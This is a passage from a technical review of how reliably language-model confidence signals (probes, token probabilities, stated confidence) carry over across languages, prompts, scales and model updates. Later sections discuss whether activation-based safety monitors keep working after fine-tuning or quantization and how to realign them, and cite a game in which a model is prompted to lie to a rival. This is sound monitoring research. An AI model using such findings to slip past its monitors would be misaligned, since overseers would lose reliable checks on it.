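| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 26% | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
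| English | 26% | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 40% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.24 / 0.11 | 23% | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.27 / 0.16 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 22% | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.14 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.16 / 0.07 | 22% | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.31 / 0.16 |

The ranking transferred well in most cases, and even better for Llama. Llama's French probe had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.78 in all ten tests on other languages, never more than 0.06 below that of the probe trained on the test language. The middle layers contributed most, which fits earlier evidence that models represent different languages similarly in those layers. But a probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well, so the learned weights are not essential.

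Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes in each of the other five languages and tested every pair of languages. They conclude that discrimination broadly falls with linguistic distance, while calibration depends on how close the model's accuracy is in the two languages. They reason that distance changes the hidden states, whereas a difference in accuracy changes the share of right answers. The effect of distance has exceptions. On MKQA, Qwen's French probe ranked Russian answers better than English ones, and a probe trained in English reached an AUROC of 0.78 in Japanese, compared with 0.64 for the French probe.

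### Slope, intercept or base rate

The lower AUROC in distant languages doesn't by itself show a smaller slope, and the poorer calibration could come from a changed base rate or a shifted intercept. It is possible to work out how much the base rate can explain. Suppose a probe is calibrated in French, where the model's accuracy is a, and accuracy in a new language is lower, at a′. If only the accuracy has changed (label shift), the probe will be overconfident at every score, and

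ECE = (a − a′) × (1 − (m₁ − m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the average confidence for right and wrong answers. Since m₁ is larger than m₀, the ECE can't exceed the drop in accuracy.

On Global-MMLU, Qwen's accuracy is 5 percentage points lower in Russian than in French. The French probe has an ECE of 0.16 in French, and the lower accuracy alone could raise that to a little over 0.2, but its ECE in Russian is 0.42. The change is more extreme for Llama on MKQA, where accuracy is 27 per cent in French and 24 per cent in Spanish, yet the French probe's ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.54. With so few right answers, an ECE that high must come mostly from overconfidence. The probe's AUROC in Spanish is still 0.77, close to the 0.81 of a probe trained in Spanish.

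An upward shift of the intercept could explain why the scores are far too high while their ranking is nearly intact. Comparing the scores of right answers in the two languages, and separately those of wrong answers, would test this. A developer who assumed that calibration follows accuracy would have expected the Spanish scores to be well calibrated. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the Spanish result, because the automatic grader agreed with native speakers on 90.3 per cent of answers overall. In Japanese, however, nearly all its errors were right answers marked wrong, which would exaggerate overconfidence.

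The probe's results also depend on where it reads the hidden state. Reading it at the last token of the question lowered the ECE from 0.54 to 0.20 for Llama in Spanish, and from 0.42 to 0.21 for Qwen in Russian. It also lowered the AUROCs, to 0.64 and 0.68, because the model had not yet produced an answer for the probe to assess.

For a distant language, the model's own answer probability can be a better signal than a probe. On MKQA, the length-adjusted probability that Qwen assigned to its whole answer needed no training and had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82 in all six languages. In Japanese it clearly beat the French probe (0.81 against 0.64). The answer probability's raw ECE was between 0.54 and 0.62, so a developer would have to recalibrate it before using it as the chance that an answer is correct.

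### One threshold for many languages

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, gave three commercial decision models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models picked the user's intention from 59 options, and a system would act on an answer if its probability was at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Among requests that a model got right both in English and in another language, the English version reached the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model.

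This comes close to a DIF test of the signal, but it matches requests only by one right answer per language, which is very rough. The model's success rate on these requests may still be higher in English, and a sound signal should then be higher in English too. For gpt-6-luna, the ECE did not differ detectably between English and any other language. So the signal may be calibrated and still cause more right answers to be withheld from people who write in Swahili.

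Yao and colleagues also used requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, with human translations into English. The English translations cleared the threshold more often than the originals, by 25.0 to 33.4 points, so the gap doesn't arise because the non-English versions are translations.

Other studies found that confidence falls less than accuracy outside English. Du and colleagues tested 25 models across 13 languages and found that accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95 per cent accuracy in English gave 90.0 per cent in Tamil.

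Whether an English threshold is too loose or too strict in other languages seems to depend on the task. Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds on English data to allow errors in 5 per cent of released answers. On XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, the error rate rose to between 7.8 and 12.4 per cent in German and French. On requests to a voice assistant, errors mostly stayed near the target, but the models released fewer answers. Jev released 46.8 per cent in English and 10.8 per cent in Swahili. A developer who tested only voice requests would conclude that an English threshold is cautious in other languages, which is false for XNLI in German and French.

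### Low-resource languages

Matching is hardest for low-resource languages, which have little training text, because the model's accuracy is so much lower in them. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions. Averaged over seven models, the AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

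Grimbly then matched the questions in two ways. Keeping only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English fell to the level in the African languages, almost removed the gap. Comparing questions that were equally hard in English left 54 to 91 per cent of the gap, depending on the difficulty measure and the weighting. But English difficulty is a poor basis for matching, because the matched questions were still harder in the African languages than in English, and a question's accuracy in English was only weakly related to its accuracy in those languages (correlation 0.35).

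The gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (correlation 0.86) and was near zero where the accuracies were equal. This is consistent with a signal that works the same way in both languages but has less to detect when nearly every question is hard. The evidence is weak, though, because where the accuracies were equal, the signal was close to chance in English too. Lower accuracy also doesn't always bring a much lower AUROC. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Mistral's accuracy was 15 per cent in low-resource languages and 34 per cent in high-resource ones, but its AUROCs were 0.625 and 0.656. Qwen 2.5 had about the same gap in accuracy, but its AUROCs were 0.604 and 0.776.

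The practical effect for a developer is large whichever explanation is right. Grimbly's models could answer only 7.6 per cent of the questions in African languages without exceeding their English error rate, compared with 50.8 per cent if the signal had ranked the same answers perfectly. Recalibrating each language cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't change the ranking, so the share of questions the models could answer at that error rate stayed the same.

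Average confidence can't replace graded answers in these languages. Across Galyukshev and Alimova's 154 combinations of model and language version, average entropy correlated with accuracy at −0.49, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. One reason may be that training can change confidence without changing accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident in low-resource languages absent from the tuning data, even when their accuracy did not improve.

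### Stated confidence and its readers

In Grimbly's African languages, verbalised confidence was less well calibrated than token probability, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 on the same questions. In English the two were about equally well calibrated. Verbalised confidence also barely separated right answers from wrong ones in the African languages, where its AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.71 in English.

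*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared confidence signals in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, using 23 models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. On average, calibration was best in English, though not significantly better than in French. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated signal. Language was still associated with calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which suggests that base rates don't explain all the differences between languages.

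When a model expresses confidence in a phrase instead of a number, the reader's language also affects how confident it sounds. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty in each language, and seven to ten native speakers judged how confident each answer sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases as more confident than most other speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain phrases as less confident. GPT-5 mini may not have written equally strong phrases in every language, which could explain some of these differences. Even so, a developer who converts "probably" and its counterparts in other languages into numbers should not use one conversion table for all of them.

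## Testing across prompts and answer formats

Comparing two prompts is simpler than comparing two subjects or languages, because the questions can stay the same. But a new prompt may change the model's answer, or it may leave the answer the same and change the value of the signal, for example by lowering a token probability. The new prompt may also ask for confidence on another scale, such as five labels instead of a percentage.

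Changing a prompt can change a model's answers without making its confidence signal less reliable. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the instruction away from the text to be classified. On two tasks with single-sentence inputs, this lowered the accuracy of all five of their main models by 6 to 47 percentage points. On two reasoning benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 6 points. If a model's confidence fell as far as its accuracy, the signal would have kept its meaning.

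A new prompt can also cause grading errors. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80 to 14 per cent. Their scoring rule checked for the correct letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models had put it elsewhere. The researchers then had the models add one final letter to the same responses, and accuracy was 81 per cent. A tester who trusted the original scores would have wrongly concluded that the models were extremely overconfident.

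### The same answer under different prompts

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) holds the answer fixed to isolate changes in the confidence signal. It tests five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs.

1. The model answers each question once, under a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". This fixes the answer, its stated confidence and its grade.
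2. The researchers place that answer after a different prompt and record the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens. The token score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which adjusts for the answer's length.
3. They compare the token scores of the same answers under the different prompts.

Since the answers and grades are identical, a change in accuracy can't explain any difference between the scores.

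| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The average ECE was almost the same, although the average score was nearly five times as high. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the plain question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The AUROC rose in every combination, which an intercept shift alone would not cause, so the prompt also changed how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence, which Kim and Kang held fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked better than token probability under one prompt and worse under the other.

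Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while asking for a probability changed it by at most 0.033. A likely reason is that the model could word the same answer in many more ways without this instruction. Two prompts can therefore give very different token scores even if neither mentions confidence.

Recalibration under one prompt did not carry over to the other. Kim and Kang fitted a separate curve for each prompt to convert token scores into probabilities. Using the other prompt's curve worsened the Brier score in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.124 or 0.149 depending on the direction. These are large increases, since the Brier scores with the matching curves were 0.170 and 0.196. A developer should set the threshold under the prompt that the system will use.

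The form of the answer also affects stated confidence. Kim and Kang supplied the answers and asked the model only for a probability. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a right answer received 0.074 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer from another model. When they used another accepted form of the right answer, the wrong answer received 0.019 more than the right one. A system that rewrites names into a house style before asking for confidence could therefore change which answers it treats as reliable.

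### The audit of three confidence formats

Ghosh and colleagues examined the reporting scale in their audit of five Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They registered their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. The models answered 500 questions from each of six sets: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, SimpleQA, GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The researchers asked for confidence in three formats:

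- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The test required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer.

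Of the 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The model passed in 26.8 per cent of those cases when it had the choice. Under this scoring, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that acted on a stated confidence of 90 per cent would never pass.

The scores bunch at the top of the scale. This ceiling effect leaves little room for differences between questions and tends to weaken correlations. A yes/no choice also limits the correlation. If a model declines to answer a quarter of the questions, the highest possible rank correlation with a score that has no ties is 0.75. But these limits don't fully explain the low correlations, since the labels and the choice to answer correlated at only 0.247 and neither uses the number scale.

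Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide this kind of disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement among samples would be better calibrated than the probe, and the probe better than stated confidence, but the ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, too close to tell apart. The signals did differ in resolution on the questions with all three. Stated confidence had half as much resolution as agreement, and the probe was in between, at 0.052. Recalibration pulls a weak signal towards the model's overall accuracy, so two formats that rank answers quite differently can both have a low ECE.

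The researchers did not test their probes under different prompts, but they compared them with a classifier that uses only word counts from the prompt, giving rarer words more weight. The probes predicted variation among sampled answers. In a follow-up analysis outside the registered plan, they first became informative about 7 per cent of the way through the layers for factual questions and 28 per cent for mathematics. At that depth, the probe did worse than the word classifier in 12 of 24 combinations, including nine of the 11 for factual questions, and tied in one more. Deeper layers beat the classifier in all 24, but the analysis included only combinations where they did. An early-layer probe that mostly follows the words of a question could easily give a different score when someone rephrases it.

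### Evidence of stability

Other studies found much steadier signals. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten signals on 11 models, most with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and kept only the prompts that led to equivalent answers. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the signal across those prompts. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation. The table gives the range of scores across four datasets for five of the signals.

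| Signal | Robustness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.96–0.98 | 0.64–0.82 |
| Token probability | 0.94–0.95 | 0.68–0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.67–0.88 |

Stated confidence was the steadiest of these signals and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. A score that never changed at all would get a perfect 1 for robustness. The probe at the end of the answer had the highest AUROC of all ten signals on three of the four datasets, but its score typically varied by 0.08 to 0.14 between instructions that meant the same thing. In an extreme case, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers to a question about an element under all ten instructions, and the probe's scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. Variation on that scale would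 make any fixed threshold unreliable. (Instructions can also change how well a probe transfers between tasks, as Poulis and colleagues found.)

Stated confidence varied more when Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for an answer. Its average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical variation rose from 0.014 to 0.087.

Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for confidence as a decimal and as a percentage on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. All five models were overconfident in both formats, and for four of them the average gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10. The gap for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but only one of the prompts produced enough readable percentages to be included. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) also reports high consistency across prompts when testing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6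 on 100 questions.

Changing the prompt can also stop a model from giving a readable confidence score. On a sentiment task, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in 0.2 per cent of cases with one version of the question and in at least 94 per cent with each of three others. If a tester drops the unreadable cases, the comparison covers only the questions on which the model followed the format.

### Why the results differ

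Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. The audit's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and Xia and colleagues found that models with up to 32 billion parameters gave less consistent scores than larger models when the request for confidence changed.

The similarity of the requests also matters. In the same analysis, scores were more strongly correlated between requests that differed in their number scale, or in a word such as "probability" or "certainty", than between requests for numbers and requests for phrases. The audit's formats differed even more from each other. A choice to pass also depends on how the model weighs the penalty for a wrong answer, so it may differ from a stated percentage even if the model's estimate of its chance of being right is the same.

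But Karmakar and Chatterjee's models were also small, and their average overconfidence barely changed between formats. Mistral 7B was right on about 28 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions and stated an average confidence of about 98 per cent in both formats. Averages this close to 100 per cent can stay the same even if the model changes which questions it is most confident about.

Robustness has a similar weakness. Suppose a model picks its confidence at random from 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 each time. The standard deviation is about 0.04, so robustness is about 0.96, even though the correlation between two prompts is zero. Scores crowded near the top of the scale could therefore explain both the audit's low correlations and the high robustness Xia and colleagues report. No study here changes one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

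A high correlation is not enough either. In this invented example, each row is a group of 100 answers.

| Share right | Confidence under prompt A | Confidence under prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The correlation between scores under the two prompts is exactly 1, and the AUROC is the same under both. But prompt B raises every score by 0.20, which is an intercept shift. With a threshold of 0.80, the system releases 100 answers under prompt A, 20 of them wrong, and 300 under prompt B, 90 of them wrong. A tester comparing prompts therefore needs the average scores of right and wrong answers as well as the correlation.

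### Changed reporting or changed ability

If a model states 95 per cent under one prompt and 80 under another, it may only be reporting more cautiously, or it may have become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. The tester picks a cut-off, such as 90, and finds the share of right answers (H) and the share of wrong answers (F) with confidence at or above it. Then

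sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion = −[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)] / 2

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity here measures how far apart the right and wrong answers are, and is not the acceptance rate of the same name used earlier. A higher criterion means that the model needs more evidence before it reports high confidence. The figures below are invented.

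| Prompt | Right answers at 90 or above | Wrong answers at 90 or above | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the criterion changes between prompts A and B. This resembles an intercept shift, which the developer can correct by moving the threshold. Under prompt C, sensitivity has halved, as it would with a smaller loading or more noise, and moving the threshold cannot restore it. Both sensitivity and criterion changed in Kim and Kang's token scores. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variances, the rise in AUROC corresponds to an increase in sensitivity from about 0.2 to 1.0. Because the average score also rose, far more answers would pass a fixed threshold.

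Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, applied signal detection to the choice of confidence scale, testing six main models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On a 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 in 68 per cent of cases and was right in 79 per cent of those. With so few values in use, a small change in the threshold for withholding answers can have no effect or a very large one. If a model mostly reports 95, raising the threshold from 94 to 96 could withhold most of its answers.

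Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured *meta-d′*. This measure usually estimates how good a model would have to be at the task itself to produce its observed confidence ratings, but their formula is simpler and matches the one for sensitivity above. They also report a ratio of meta-d′ to task performance, but they define both parts from the confidence scores, so the ratio is not the standard measure of metacognitive efficiency. The table gives meta-d′.

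| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The scale from 0 to 20 did best for every model, but its advantage over 0 to 100 is small. For GPT-5.2, under the same normal assumption, the advantage is equivalent to AUROC rising from about 0.90 to 0.91. Raising the lower limit to 60 had a larger, harmful effect, equivalent to AUROC falling to about 0.84. The models did not spread their reports over the new range, and the middle 90 per cent of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1 per cent of it.

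Part of that loss may come from the way Dai and Wang compare scales. They convert every report to a number between 0 and 1 and count it as high confidence if it is above 0.9 or, in a second version, 0.95. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 100 but 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100. If a model reported 95 on both scales, its report on the narrower one would therefore fall below the 0.9 threshold, even if its judgement of the answer had not changed.

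## Testing after fine-tuning, compression and model replacement

Developers often fine-tune a deployed model on new data, compress it to make it cheaper to run, and eventually replace it. Each of these changes can alter the hidden states that a confidence probe takes as input, so the probe's scores can change meaning even if the probe itself stays the same.

As when comparing two prompts, a tester can run two versions of a model on the same questions. Each question then serves as its own comparison, so the test needs fewer of them. If scores under the two versions correlate at 0.9 across questions, measuring the average change takes only a tenth as many questions per version as it would with separate sets. The questions must not appear in the fine-tuning data, or the new version will do unusually well on them.

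The update may also change the answers. If the old version gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the new one gives Canberra, a sound probe should score the new answer higher. The tester can remove this effect by running both versions on the same fixed answers, as Kim and Kang did when comparing prompts. The new version may still be better at recognising a wrong answer, however.

### Frozen and refitted probes

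After a model update, the tester can apply the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train another on the new version's hidden states (a refitted probe). Applying the frozen probe shows whether it still works. Refitting shows only whether the hidden states still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can use, so a good result from a refitted probe is no reason to trust the one already in use.

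| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | Ranks well | The old direction still works, though the threshold may not |
| Ranks badly | Ranks well | The information is still there, but in a different direction |
| Ranks badly | Ranks badly | The information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it |
| Ranks well | Ranks badly | The new training data were too few or taught the probe something else |

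*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested frozen and refitted probes on successive versions of a model. The probes decoded which task the prompt had assigned to which name, rather than the model's confidence. During reinforcement learning, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

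Refitting a probe can also create differences that don't come from the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Probes for the true bit were trained on conversations with allies and tested on conversations with rivals, using 14 wordings of the system prompt and the same model weights. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so a probe trained on those conversations can learn either.

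A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. When the model had to infer the bit from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, a frozen probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both. The same ambiguity affects confidence probes. An answer's correctness and the model's own judgement of it usually agree, so a refitted probe may track a different mixture of the two than the old one did.

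### How often frozen monitors fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on twelve routine updates to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were safety monitors, not confidence probes. They classified prompts by whether the request was harmful, whether the text contained personal information, whether the situation was high-stakes, and whether a request that sounded unsafe was actually unsafe (the refusal monitor).

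Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Duan trained LoRA adapters for instruction following, safety and privacy, and tested each as both a separate add-on and merged into the model. Duan also tested QLoRA, which here trained a safety adapter on a model already quantized to four bits.

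Each monitor had probes at six layers, with five probes per layer trained on different subsamples. Three quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
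| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ or AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Engineers design quantization to preserve what the model computes, and Duan suggests that this also preserves the hidden states, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. Failures occurred in nearly the same combinations whether the adapters were separate or merged, so the damage came from the new weights, not from how the system served them. The percentages are less precise than 2,520 combinations would suggest, because there were only two models and probes for the same monitor and layer share most of their training data.

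Large drops occurred in 57 per cent of combinations for the personal information monitor, 36 per cent for harmfulness, 21 per cent for high stakes and 8 per cent for refusal. Part of this spread comes from the measure, because the same drop in AUROC reflects a larger loss of separation between the two classes when the starting value is near 1. The refusal monitor started at a median of 0.993 and the personal information monitor at 0.848. If scores are normally distributed with equal variances, a drop of 0.05 means that the gap between the classes shrinks by 1.2 standard deviations for the refusal monitor but by less than 0.3 for the personal information monitor. Measured in standard deviations, their median losses are much closer, at roughly 0.3 for refusal and 0.5 for personal information. Most of the confidence probes described earlier have AUROCs nearer to 0.85 than to 0.99, so a rule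 based on a fixed drop in AUROC would flag them easily.

Before testing an updated model, Duan could partly predict which monitors would get worse, using information such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the spread of the hidden states. When Duan withheld a whole family of updates from the predictor's training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. When Duan withheld a model instead, the predictor's advantage over the table was only 0.03. Duan recommends using such predictions to decide which monitors to check first, not to replace the checks.

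The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning probably carries over to confidence probes, since it depends on how much the hidden states change, but the percentages may not. In a check on 12 combinations, probes applied to the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes applied to the prompt lost 0.030. If that holds more widely, a confidence probe applied to the end of the answer is more vulnerable to model changes than Duan's main results suggest.

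### Realigning the activations

When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the models, but the old probes were using the wrong direction to extract it, which suggested a repair that needs no labels.

1. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions and saves the hidden states in pairs.
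2. From these pairs, the developer fits a map A that takes each new hidden state back towards its old partner.
3. The frozen probe then reads Ah instead of the new hidden state h.

Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair, and it met the repair standard in all of them. The personal information monitor's AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the repair brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse.

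*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the same kind of repair in all nine cases it examined. Rotating the hidden states corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing them along about 16 to 64 directions. The paper also describes training that made even new probes less accurate. Realignment can't help in that case because the information is gone.

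A single map for the whole layer may also be too simple, because it can't fully reverse many different local changes. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved the hidden states for entities that were not in the training data. The average cosine distance was about 0.11, and the entities' nearest neighbours also changed, so the hidden states did not all move in the same way.

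Duan judged the repairs by AUROC alone, counting a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. Duan also reports that no monitor needed its scores recalibrated, but recalibration could not have helped a monitor meet this criterion, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, which recalibration leaves unchanged. The old thresholds may therefore have been wrong for the realigned scores without the test detecting it.

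A further problem for confidence probes is that their target can change with the model. A harmful request is harmful for every version, but a new version may correctly answer a question that the old one got wrong. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's log-odds of being right by 1 on every question, so that its accuracy on one group of questions rises from 60 to 80 per cent. A sound probe's raw score should also rise by 1. But if the map includes a constant, fitting it on paired hidden states removes the whole average difference between versions, including the part that reflects the improvement. The realigned probe still gives those questions a confidence of 0.6, which was right for the old version. Its AUROC is unaffected, but the system now withholds answers that it should release. If fine-tuning had made the model worse, the same realignment would leave the probe's confidence too high.

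### Tuned and distilled successors

Most chat models start as a base model trained only to continue text, which the developer then fine-tunes to follow instructions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe that separates true from false statements still works after fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's direction was the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones, calculated from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On the tuned models, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than a probe from the tuned model itself. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the cut-off, so the cut-off can't have moved far either. But the researchers supplied the statements, whereas a confidence probe has to assess the model's own answers.

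The direction that controls refusals did not transfer from the base model to the tuned model. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. Duan's refusal monitor, by contrast, was stable, probably because it only classified prompts and because Duan's models were already instruction-tuned when the first probe was trained.

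Tsatsos (2026) examined a larger change in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a distilled version. DeepSeek had trained the distilled versions on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The table also gives the angle by which the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated.

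| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled | Rotation | AUROC on tuned | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

If the two classes form round, normally distributed clouds, rotating the line between their centres by an angle θ multiplies their separation along the probe's direction by cos θ. A rotation of 30 degrees would therefore keep 87 per cent of the separation and lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, compared with the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the angles, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

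The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. Tsatsos also tested the probes on 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of them on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. On the benchmark these prompts came from, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. The prompts and labels were the same for both versions, so a changed base rate can't explain the extra false alarms. The scores must have moved relative to the threshold. This is evidence against scalar invariance, although the probes detect harmful requests rather than errors.

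In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models that had undergone only reinforcement learning. Their hidden states were almost identical to the base models', and the probes' AUROCs changed by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a substantial loss after reinforcement learning in a different model and with a different target, so a developer can't judge from the type of training alone whether a probe is safe to keep using.

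### How post-training changes confidence

Fine-tuning can also change signals that don't depend on a probe. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found the direction in each base model's hidden states that separates high from low stated confidence. They then added multiples of this direction to the hidden states of the model's instruction-tuned version. The table gives the tuned models' average stated confidence, in per cent.

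| Tuned model | Steered by −0.50 | Not steered | Steered by +0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 88.4 | 94.1 |
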